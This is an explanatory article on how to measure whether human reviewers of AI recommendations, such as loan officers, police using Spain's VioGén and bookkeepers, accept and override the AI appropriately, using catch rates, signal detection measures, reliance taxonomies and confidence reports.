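# Measuring How Well Human Reviewers of AI Recommendations Are Calibrated, and Designing Oversight Around the Results

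## What it means for a reviewer of AI recommendations to be well calibrated

In many organisations, an AI system recommends a decision and a person, the reviewer, accepts or overrides it before it takes effect. Lenders do this with loan applications, hospitals with scans, and courts with bail. In some fields, the law requires human oversight. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires ongoing human oversight of it (*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, 2026). Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. To achieve this, the reviewer has to accept the AI's recommendation when it is right, override it when it is wrong, and know how sure to be. A reviewer who does all this reliably is well calibrated.

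### One loan application, step by step

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang decides on loans. A customer officer collects the applicant's details and financial statements. An AI model combines these with more than 20,000 other variables and produces a report recommending approval or refusal, with an amount, an interest rate and a term. Suppose the report recommends refusal. The company assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the customer officer, asking about anything unclear. The loan officer can then let the refusal stand or approve the loan, and must write down the reasons.

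The process consists of a recommendation ("refuse"), a review (the report and the meeting), an acceptance or override, and an outcome (the borrower repays or doesn't, or the applicant leaves without a loan). Overrides are routine at this company. About 61 percent of the 18,490 approved loans that Chen and colleagues analysed had started as an AI refusal.

Judging whether the officer was right to override the AI requires a reference answer, the answer that counts as correct when scoring the decision. For a loan, the reference answer can be based on repayment, measured either by default or by profit. The lender records a default when a payment is more than ten days late, but it nearly always recovers the principal eventually, so Chen and colleagues had too few real losses to study and compared profits instead. If a borrower pays three weeks late, with interest, the AI's "refuse" is correct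 by the first standard and quite possibly wrong by the second. When the officer lets a refusal stand, there is no loan to observe, and the lender may not even keep the file because of privacy rules.

### Two kinds of calibration

Reliance calibration is how consistently a reviewer accepts the AI's recommendations when they are right and overrides them when they are wrong. Confidence calibration is how closely a reviewer's stated certainty matches how often the reviewer is right. If a well-calibrated reviewer reports being 80 percent certain of each decision in a batch, about 80 percent of those decisions should be correct.

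A reviewer can have well-calibrated confidence without being good at catching the AI's errors, or the reverse. For example, two loan officers each review the same 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Officer A overrides 16 of the wrong recommendations and 4 of the right ones, so 92 of her final decisions are correct, but she reports 60 percent confidence in every decision. Officer B accepts all 100 recommendations and reports 80 percent confidence in every decision. B's confidence is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 80 of the 100 decisions are correct, but B caught none of the AI's errors. A caught most of them but is badly underconfident, which leads to unnecessary reviews if the lender sends low-confidence decisions for a second opinion.

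In practice the two go together, but loosely. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, had 94 people recruited online predict whether each of 20 individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction, stated their confidence in it, saw the AI's prediction and then decided again. The worse a participant's confidence calibration, the more often that participant wrongly rejected good advice (a correlation of 0.40) and ended up wrong alongside bad advice (0.34). Those are moderate correlations, where 1 would mean that the two rise in lockstep. In a later experiment the same researchers improved people's confidence calibration. Participants then rejected less good advice, but they went along with bad advice as much as before. An organisation that measures only confidence would therefore learn rather little about whether its reviewers catch errors. (Ma and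 colleagues asked about confidence in the first, unaided judgement, whereas officers A and B were rating their final decisions. Either is a sensible thing to measure, as long as nobody mixes them up.)

Reviewers can't directly follow the rule "accept when right, reject when wrong," because they don't see whether the AI is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes this complication in defining reliance calibration. A reviewer has to estimate from the case and the recommendation how likely the recommendation is to be correct, and then choose. For example, refusing a loan applicant with a 30 percent chance of default may be sensible, even though such an applicant will usually repay. A single case therefore reveals very little about a reviewer's calibration, which can only be judged over many cases.

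Guo and colleagues also point out that two faults can produce the same poor record. A reviewer may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or may follow it about the right amount but on the wrong cases. Telling the reviewer how accurate the AI is could help correct a mistaken belief about its overall accuracy, but would do much less for someone who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones. Failing to separate these faults has confused researchers. In several experiments where the human-AI team did worse than the AI alone, most of the loss came from people accepting the AI's mistakes, even though the team's worse performance suggests that they followed the AI too little.

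### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is overriding a right one. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, used the older terms misuse and disuse for much the same failures. When the AI recommends refusing a loan, an over-reliant reviewer turns away someone who would have repaid, and an under-reliant reviewer lends to someone who won't. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) instead compares the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. By that standard, following imperfect advice can be harmless if the person would have done no better.

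Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is only one cause of over-reliance, since a conscientious officer can go through every document and still miss a forged invoice. Studies often don't separate automation bias from the other causes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, coded every instance of following incorrect advice as automation bias, and put the figure at 9.0 percent for the public and 3.9 percent for the cadets. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a stricter count that includes only cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. The stricter count better isolates the machine's influence, but it leaves out reviewers who never formed a view of their own, arguably the clearest case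 of automation bias.

The cadets were less prone to follow bad advice, but not correspondingly more willing to follow good advice. A low rate of over-reliance is no evidence of a low rate of under-reliance, so anyone assessing reviewers has to measure both.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra work, or when they had more favourable attitudes toward AI.

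### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The link between trust and reliance is too weak to infer how reviewers use a system's recommendations from how much they say they trust it. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help when the situation is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does with the recommendation. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance, particularly when people cannot fully understand the automation, and the annotation experiment fits that. But a loan officer may distrust the model and still accept its refusals because forty applications are waiting. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that people's reported trust does not necessarily reveal whether they rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of those experiments used novices, so there is much less evidence about professional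 reviewers than the number of papers suggests.

Accepting a recommendation also differs from relying on it. If an officer would have refused the applicant anyway and accepts the AI's "refuse", the officer has agreed with the AI, but nobody can tell whether the recommendation made any difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes this point, and Guo and colleagues count reliance only where the person's own judgement differs from the AI's. Finding those cases requires recording the reviewer's judgement before showing the AI's. Reliance calibration, as defined above, covers all decisions, including agreements, because the final decision affects the applicant however the officer reached it. The narrower measure is better for working out how the AI changes people's minds.

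### How a reviewer can make decisions worse

An override replaces the AI's answer with the reviewer's, which removes an error if the AI was wrong and adds one if it was right. Suppose an officer C reviews the same 100 recommendations and overrides 10 of the 20 wrong ones and 16 of the 80 right ones. C has caught half of the AI's mistakes, but C's final decisions are correct 74 times, while the AI alone would have been correct 80 times. With a more accurate AI, the same override rates would do more harm, because there would be fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil.

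There is some reason to worry about officers like C in lending. In a randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (*Rise of the Machines*, 2025) found that algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2 percent higher profits than human underwriting, with default rates 6.8 percent lower. The experiment compared the algorithm with people working in its place, so it doesn't show that review does harm, but it does mean that an officer who overrides on a general impression starts at a disadvantage. One officer at the Zhejiang lender told Chen and colleagues that "we have better judgement than the model". The officers there did add value on average, with a mean profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, against an estimated 12,109 had the company followed the AI. The second figure is an estimate because nobody can observe the loans that the AI's terms would have produced. Yet the officer's changes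 lowered the value in about 43 percent of loans.

Selectivity seems to separate useful overrides from harmful ones. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators working with an algorithm outperformed both the evaluators alone and the algorithm alone. Lu explained in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected specific mistakes, often after noticing that the algorithm's stated reasons didn't fit together. Too much disagreement made the decisions worse. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with it, but made them better at choosing when to disagree.

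Results elsewhere are mixed. In bail decisions, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that giving a judge a risk-scoring tool's recommendations did not significantly improve decisions, and that the overrides were not reliably correct. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) found that banking and hiring professionals in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI just as readily as one designed to be fair. By contrast, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports that giving bankers at a large European savings bank the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not lower its quality. The tasks, people and systems differ so much across these studies that a lender can't infer from them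 what its own officers are doing.

### What a reviewer needs in order to be effective

Some reviewers never had a chance of doing well. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person overseeing an AI system has to meet:

- causal power: a real ability to change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it;
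- self-control: the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or sheer tedium can take away;
- fitting intentions: actually wanting to reduce the risk.

A loan officer whose manager reverses every override lacks the first condition. One who sees "refuse" and little else lacks the second. The Zhejiang data suggest failures of the other two, since officers added less value during the busiest hours of the day and also when the borrower came from their own hometown. The conditions can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues suggest that holding reviewers accountable may make them more attentive, but that having to file a report after every override may discourage justified ones. A poor calibration result combines the effects of all these conditions, so someone still has to find out which one failed.

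### Two ways of designing oversight

An organisation can decide how much human review a decision gets by testing its reviewers on cases with reference answers and giving them the role that the results justify. Walter (2023) stated an early, blunt version of this idea in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, saying that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or adds to it.

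The organisation can instead sort decisions into tiers by how serious an error would be, and require more review for the higher tiers. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) applies this approach to a bank loan. It rates the AI's influence on the decision as high, along with the consequences of a mistake, which include financial losses and breaches of fair-lending rules. It therefore gives the final say to a loan officer or risk manager who can override the AI or suspend its use. A lender using this approach would start with how much a wrong refusal harms the applicant and the bank, whereas under the first approach it would start by counting how many of the AI's wrong refusals its officers catch.

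## Scoring a reviewer's decisions

Counting the wrong recommendations that a reviewer catches takes work, because somebody first has to establish which ones were wrong. The review system's log takes far less work to use. It typically shows how often each reviewer overrides the AI, how long each decision takes, and how often a reviewer changes an earlier decision. But these figures are very weak evidence of how good a reviewer's decisions are.

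### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Two reviewers, A and B (not the loan officers from the previous section), each review all 1,000. A overrides 70 of the wrong recommendations and 30 of the right ones. B overrides 10 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones.

A's final decisions are correct 940 times (870 right recommendations left alone, plus 70 errors corrected), and B's only 820 times (810 plus 10). The AI alone would have been correct 900 times, so review by A adds 40 correct decisions and review by B loses 80. B does exactly as well as someone who overrides one case in ten at random. Yet the two reviewers look identical in the log, with 100 overrides each, a rate of 10 percent. A manager who knows that the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time might find that rate reassuring.

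Two rates tell them apart:

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{\text{wrong recommendations overridden}}{\text{all wrong recommendations}} \qquad \text{false override rate} = \frac{\text{right recommendations overridden}}{\text{all right recommendations}}$$

A has a catch rate of 70/100 = 0.70 and a false override rate of 30/900 = 0.033. For B, both rates are 0.10.

A reviewer who overrides everything has a perfect catch rate but, in this example, a final accuracy of 10 percent. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in designing tests of how well people work with an AI assistant. Scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion, so the tests also place true but surprising statements beside the errors and penalise candidates who change the true ones.

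Peh and colleagues keep speed out of the score for a similar reason. The fastest candidate is always the one who submits the AI's output without reading it. They record the time and report it beside the result, but only for candidates who pass.

### The 95 percent agreement in Spain's VioGén system

Regulators and auditors quote agreement rates as evidence about oversight. One example concerns VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, and VioGén returns one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", which determines how much protection the woman gets. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95 percent of cases. Eticas concluded that officers treat the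 score as more than a recommendation and delegate their judgement to it. The European Data Protection Supervisor repeats the figure in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as an example of what auditors should examine, but acknowledges that high agreement may simply reflect trust in the tool.

The figure is weak evidence. Eticas took it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona and never got access to the original data behind VioGén. Officers can raise the score but cannot lower it, so an officer who considers a "high" rating exaggerated still counts as agreeing. Officers also supply the answers VioGén uses to calculate the score, so they have partly shaped the recommendation before they review it. Agreement may also rise for reasons unrelated to the tool's accuracy or the officers' skill. For example, Eticas cites an observation that officers relied more on the automatic score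 when the pandemic increased their workload.

Most importantly, the 95 percent figure doesn't measure how many of the accepted scores were too low. The Star's *an algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. Her death alone doesn't show that the rating was a bad estimate, since some low-risk cases will end in violence even under a sound system. But her case appears in the log as an agreement, the same as a case in which nothing happened.

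### An accounting study of what logs reveal

Combining several signals from the log might work better than using one. Sinha and Pandey (2026) tried this in *Knowing What You Know* at Docyt, the accounting-software firm where they work. A model assigns each financial transaction to categories, such as the vendor and the account, and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects them. The logs covered 541,621 reviews by 483 reviewers over six months. Reviewers confirmed the model's answer 71 percent of the time.

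Sinha and Pandey scored each pairing of a bookkeeper with a client business, provided it had at least 20 reviews, which left 3,579 pairings. Their behavioural profile was

$$0.4 \times \text{time score} + 0.3 \times (1 - \text{self-correction rate}) + 0.3 \times \text{consistency}$$

The time score is highest when reviews average 30 to 300 seconds and half as high for an average under 10 seconds. The self-correction rate is the share of decisions that the bookkeeper later undid. Consistency measures how many times in a row the bookkeeper gives the same response, either confirming or correcting, and an average run of five earns full marks.

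They then checked the profile against whether each correction survived, meaning that no other reviewer later overturned it. The bookkeepers who behaved most like experts apparently did worst, with 68.8 percent of corrections surviving among pairings with a high profile, compared with 98.7 percent among those with a low profile.

To explain this, Sinha and Pandey looked at bookkeepers who rarely revised their own decisions, and split them by survival:

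| Group | Pairings | Average profile | Corrections that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert" (survival of at least 85%) | 1,211 | 70.1 | 99.2% |
| "Overconfident" (survival below 85%) | 577 | 76.2 | 5.2% |

The formula can give a poor reviewer a good profile. A bookkeeper who confirms everything in under ten seconds and never revisits a decision gets 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8, or 80 on the table's scale, which is higher than the average of either group.

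The survival figures are much less reliable than they look, though. A correction survives if nobody checks it again, or if the next person makes the same mistake. The survival rate also counts only corrections, so a bookkeeper who makes five safe corrections and confirms 95 wrong categories has a rate of 100 percent. It doesn't measure the catch rate. At best, it approximates the share of overrides that were right, which is 70 percent for reviewer A and 10 percent for reviewer B.

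The contrast between 5.2 and 99.2 percent also largely follows from Sinha and Pandey's use of survival to define the two groups. Their actual finding is the modest difference in profile, 76.2 against 70.1. The 68.8 percent doesn't add independent evidence either. The average of the two groups' survival rates, weighted by the number of pairings, is 68.9 percent, so the "high profile" pairings are probably mostly the same pairings as in the two groups.

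Sinha and Pandey also put survival across the whole system at 98.4 percent. That is only possible if the 577 "overconfident" pairings, 16 percent of the total, made about 1 percent of the corrections, or two or three each in six months. That is too few to give a reliable survival rate, and it may be more accurate to say that these bookkeepers rarely correct anything than to call them overconfident.

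Sinha and Pandey acknowledge that survival is only a proxy, and they report that their own profile failed. Still, they are employees describing their firm's own system, on a single platform. Their general conclusion, that nobody should assess an individual from behaviour alone, seems right, and the example of A and B supports it without any data. The size of the reversal, however, depends on data from that one platform. When they counted the profile only for reviewers whose corrections survived, it barely correlated with catching errors in hard cases (0.07).

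They also conclude that the job doesn't teach reviewers to be better calibrated, because survival stayed between 98.5 and 99.4 percent from a reviewer's first week to beyond the sixteenth. But survival started at 98.6 percent and had almost no room to rise, so this measure could hardly have detected learning.

Another attempt, by Sinha and Pandey, failed. They estimated each reviewer's value by how much worse the retrained model would perform without that person's corrections. The estimates were related only to how many decisions the person had reviewed (a correlation of 0.24). The model effectively learns from a majority vote, and removing one voter rarely changes the majority, so even a very good reviewer can make no measurable difference to the system.

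### Using the same logs to decide what people review

Sinha and Pandey also used the logs to choose which transactions a person should review. They trained a second model to estimate how likely a reviewer was to confirm each recommendation, and tested it on businesses left out of its training data. If the fifth of transactions with the lowest estimates went to reviewers and the rest went through automatically, 92.5 percent of those sent to reviewers would be transactions that a reviewer had corrected. Sinha and Pandey call these genuine errors.

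For every 1,000 transactions, reviewers would see 200 and change 185. The other 800 would be approved automatically, including about 76 that a reviewer would have changed, or 29.1 percent of all corrections. Sorting by the original model's own confidence would miss about 95, or 36.3 percent of corrections. The second model is an improvement, but a reviewer would still have corrected nearly one in ten of the automatic approvals.

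The bigger problem is that a case counts as a "genuine error" here only if a reviewer changed it. If reviewers habitually miss a certain kind of mistake, the second model learns to treat such cases as safe and stops sending them for review. Detecting this would require reference answers from a source other than those reviewers.

### Separating skill from readiness to override

An organisation that has reference answers can calculate a reviewer's catch rate and false override rate. But a reviewer who becomes more suspicious will raise both rates without getting any better at spotting errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates the ability to spot errors from the tendency to suspect them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for applying it to people who oversee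 AI. They count unfair recommendations as errors as well as inaccurate ones, which requires somebody to choose a standard of fairness first.

The theory supposes that every recommendation gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong recommendations look worse on average, but some wrong ones look fine and some right ones look suspicious. In the usual version, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point at which an impression becomes bad enough for the reviewer to override, measured from halfway between the centres. With H for the catch rate and F for the false override rate,

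$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve (0.50 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1). Any spreadsheet can calculate it.

For reviewer A, Φ⁻¹(0.70) is 0.52 and Φ⁻¹(0.033) is −1.83, so d′ is about 2.36 and c about 0.65. For B, both values are −1.28, so d′ is 0 and c is 1.28. A sensitivity of 0 means B cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones. A positive criterion means the reviewer wants fairly strong evidence of an error before overriding, and a negative one means the reviewer is predisposed to reject recommendations.

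Two more reviewers, working through the same 1,000 cases, show why it's worth having both numbers:

| Reviewer | Override rate | Catch rate | False override rate | d′ | c | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.70 | 0.033 | 2.36 | 0.65 | 94% |
| B | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.28 | 82% |
| D: A's sensitivity, criterion of 0 | 20% | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2.36 | 0 | 88% |
| E: 50 errors caught, 50 right answers spoiled | 10% | 0.50 | 0.056 | 1.59 | 0.80 | 90% |

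D is as good as A at spotting errors and catches more of them, yet ends up less accurate than the AI alone. Right recommendations are so common that overriding 12 percent of them costs 107 correct decisions, more than the 88 that D gains. Training D to recognise errors would miss the point, since what D needs is a higher threshold. (Where the threshold should be depends on how common errors are and what each kind costs, which the next section works out.)

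E's final accuracy is 90 percent, the same as for someone who accepts every recommendation, so accuracy alone can be as misleading as the override rate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related point about equally accurate analysts who use different kinds of AI support. One system recommends a conclusion, while the other presents evidence for and against several hypotheses. Analysts who used the second system kept roughly the threshold they had without AI, so analysts with the same accuracy may still make mistakes on different cases.

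The distinction also helps explain why a change to the review screen had an effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) considers what happens when a reviewer checking an AI's answer also sees a long record of the steps behind it. A drop in accuracy would fit two explanations. The record might look so rigorous that errors become harder to spot, which would lower sensitivity. Or each extra step might give the reviewer another reason for doubt, which would make the criterion more negative and lead to more rejections of correct work, with sensitivity unchanged.

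Both d′ and the criterion depend on the test as well as the reviewer. If the AI's mistakes in a test are blatant, every reviewer will have a high d′. If the two curves differ in width, d′ will shift somewhat with the criterion, so the two measures are only approximately separate.

### Rates of 0 or 1

The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because Φ⁻¹ is then infinite. As Peh and colleagues point out, this happens often, since a checking exercise usually contains few errors and a good candidate may catch them all. The log-linear correction gets round the problem by adding half a case to each count and a whole case to each total:

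$$H^* = \frac{\text{wrong recommendations overridden} + 0.5}{\text{wrong recommendations} + 1} \qquad F^* = \frac{\text{right recommendations overridden} + 0.5}{\text{right recommendations} + 1}$$

The correction barely changes reviewer A's d′, from 2.36 to 2.35, but it matters a lot in short tests. Someone who catches 5 errors out of 5 and overrides 2 right recommendations out of 45 gets a d′ of 2.99. The same rates on ten times as many cases (50 out of 50, and 20 out of 450) give 4.02. Corrected scores from tests of different lengths are therefore not comparable when a reviewer catches every error.

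Studies differ on when to apply the correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, applies it only to rates of exactly 0 or 1. When comparing reviewers, it seems better to apply it to everyone, because correcting only those extreme rates lowers perfect scores but leaves nearly perfect ones unchanged.

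### Three ways of scoring reliance

The catch rate counts every accepted AI error the same way, whether the reviewer would have made the same mistake alone or abandoned a correct answer. Distinguishing these cases requires recording the reviewer's own decision before they see the AI's.

Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments in their review by how they score people's decisions. Ten compare only the advice and the final decision, which the review calls the traditional view. Ten examine what people do when their first decision differs from the advice (the appropriateness view). Two assess whether the technology's influence on people was good or bad (the dominance view).

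The reviewer's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table lists the name of each under the three views, with made-up counts for a reviewer who decides 400 yes-or-no cases.

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 30 | over-reliance | not scored | detrimental reliance |
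| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate reliance | not scored | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 20 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 60 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 12 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 8 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
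| right | right | wrong | 0 | under-reliance | not scored | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | 270 | appropriate reliance | not scored | beneficial reliance |

**The traditional view** consists of the catch rate and the false override rate. The AI was wrong 50 times and the reviewer accepted 42 of those errors, so the catch rate is 8/50 = 0.16. The reviewer overrode 20 of the AI's 350 correct recommendations, so the false override rate is 20/350 = 0.057. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) argues that this view cannot separate the AI's influence from what would have happened anyway. In this example, the reviewer would have made 30 of the 42 accepted errors without the AI.

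**The appropriateness view** comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They leave out the four combinations in which the first decision and the advice agree, since agreement is no evidence of reliance. If the final decision then differs from both, something other than reliance must have produced it. The remaining cases yield two scores:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches from a wrong first decision to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first decision and right advice}} = \frac{60}{80} = 0.75$$

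$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{refusals to switch from a right first decision to wrong advice}}{\text{cases with a right first decision and wrong advice}} = \frac{8}{20} = 0.40$$

Each score runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The reviewer in the example usually accepts help when it is needed, but defers to the AI too easily when it is wrong. The reviewer's final decision is right in 68 of the 100 disagreements, whereas always following the AI would have been right in 80.

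Neither score means much without the other. A person who always switches gets 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, and a person who never switches gets the reverse. A simple check is to compare how often someone switches to right advice with how often they switch to wrong advice. In the example that is 0.75 against 0.60 (1 minus 0.40), so the reviewer has some discernment, but not much. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this formally, treating the first number as a hit rate and the second as a false-alarm rate and calculating d′ from them. For this reviewer d′ would be 0.42. (A "hit" here is accepting right advice, whereas in the earlier calculation it was overriding wrong advice, so the two versions of d′ measure different things.)

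The same check changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own results. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI. They had selected the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. When the advice came without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30 percent and relative self-reliance 72 percent. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72 percent as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched to right advice 30 percent of the time and to wrong advice 28 percent of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two (a d′ of about 0.04, going by the group averages) and were simply reluctant to switch. Their unaided accuracy was only about 55 percent on a two-way choice, so many of the right first decisions they stuck to must have been lucky guesses.

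A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance rose to 39 percent and relative self-reliance stayed about the same, at 69 percent, which raises d′ to roughly 0.23. The two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have missed the change.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* offers a more extreme case. Its 46 participants diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue, with advice from two models, one trained mostly on dengue cases. With that model, relative AI reliance was 0.12 and relative self-reliance was 0.75. With the balanced model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58. The researchers suggest that people noticed the first model's bias and came to rely on themselves instead. Even if they did, they still gave up a right first answer in 25 percent of the cases where the advice was wrong, and took right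 advice in only 12 percent of the cases where their first answer was wrong.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes simpler measures of the same behaviour, which some experiments use. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer, 72 out of 100 in the example. Like the override rate, it doesn't reflect whether switching was a good idea. Accuracy with initial disagreement, 68 out of 100 here, does reflect this, but it combines the two kinds of error into one number.

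**The dominance view**, from Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, gives all eight combinations a name. Some of the names are confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance" is the same event as "correct AI reliance", namely dropping a wrong answer for the AI's right one. The view has two main scores, which Casolin and colleagues write as odds ratios. With N for the total number of cases,

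$$\text{detrimental algorithmic aversion} = \frac{20}{N-20} \times \frac{N-60}{60} \qquad \text{automation bias} = \frac{12}{N-12} \times \frac{N-8}{8}$$

The aversion score compares how often the reviewer failed to take right advice (20) with how often they took it (60). The automation bias score compares how often they gave in to wrong advice (12) with how often they resisted it (8). With N = 400, the scores are 0.30 and 1.52. An aversion score below 1 means that the AI corrected the reviewer's mistakes more often than it failed to, and an automation bias score above 1 means that it misled a reviewer who had been right more often than it failed to. The scores give much the same information as 0.75 and 0.40, but they are harder to read, and the automation bias formula divides by zero if the reviewer never resists wrong advice. "Automation bias" also has a narrower meaning here than usual.

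Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), again including Cabitza, have since developed further measures of influence in *Under what influence*. In their data, AI had the most influence on decisions about X-rays, while people reading MRI scans stuck to their first answers so strongly that they lost much of the possible benefit. Such differences had not shown up in agreement scores.

The choice of view matters most for mistakes that the reviewer and the AI share, of which there were 30 in the 400 cases. These mistakes lower the catch rate to 0.16 but don't affect relative self-reliance, which is 0.40, so an organisation that looked only at the appropriateness scores would miss them.

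### Which scores need a first decision

Computing the override rate requires only the log. The catch rate, the false override rate, d′ and the criterion also require reference answers, but they can be computed even if the reviewer sees the recommendation on opening the file. Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance, the switch fraction and the dominance scores all require a decision recorded before the reviewer sees the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 20 experiments that collected one. In ordinary work, collecting it means that reviewers judge every case twice. It also changes the procedure under study, because a reviewer who has already committed to an answer may treat the AI's differently.

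*Beyond AI advice* avoids this problem by comparing groups of people. Suppose that 60 percent of a group working without AI get a case right, and that 80 percent of a similar group get it right with correct advice from the AI. The advice could have corrected the 40 percent who would otherwise have been wrong, and it apparently corrected 20 percent, so the estimated acceptance rate is 0.5. The same calculation for cases with wrong advice gives the rate of harmful acceptance. A hospital could do this by withholding the AI from some readers for a while, though it would learn only how its readers respond on average, not how any individual reader does.

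Whichever records an organisation keeps, none of these scores captures all the value a reviewer gets from AI. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that studies of AI in medicine judge it mostly by trust, reliance, acceptance or performance on the task the AI was trained for, and so miss other kinds of value to clinicians. For example, if AI helps a doctor reach the same diagnosis in half the time, the doctor's catch rate doesn't change.

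## Scoring confidence and finding the right threshold for overriding

A log entry for an override looks the same whether the reviewer was almost certain or close to guessing. If reviewers also state how sure they are, an organisation can send the doubtful decisions for a second opinion. It can also check whether a reviewer requires too much or too little evidence before overriding. The right amount depends on how serious it is to override a correct recommendation compared with accepting a wrong one.

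### Asking reviewers how sure they are

The usual method is to ask reviewers, with each decision, how likely it is to be right. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* describes a quicker method, in which people estimate at the end of a series what percentage of their answers were correct. This gives a single figure that can be used to detect general overconfidence, but not to find the decisions a reviewer was unsure about.

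Reviewers need to give their confidence as percentages. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, a study of people who had guidance from either a human or an AI, used a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". Such ratings can show whether people feel surer when they are right, but not whether they are overconfident, because a 4 doesn't correspond to any particular share of right answers.

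The confidence reviewers report also depends on whether they have seen the AI's answer. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the confidence the AI displays. This worsens calibration in overconfident people who are less sure than the AI and improves it in those who are surer. People may also take credit for the AI's work. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), they gained about 3 points from the AI and overestimated their own performance by about 4. An organisation that wants to learn about a reviewer's own judgement should therefore ask for their confidence before showing the AI's answer. To choose which decisions get a second opinion, it needs the reviewer's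 confidence in the final decision, even if that confidence is inflated.

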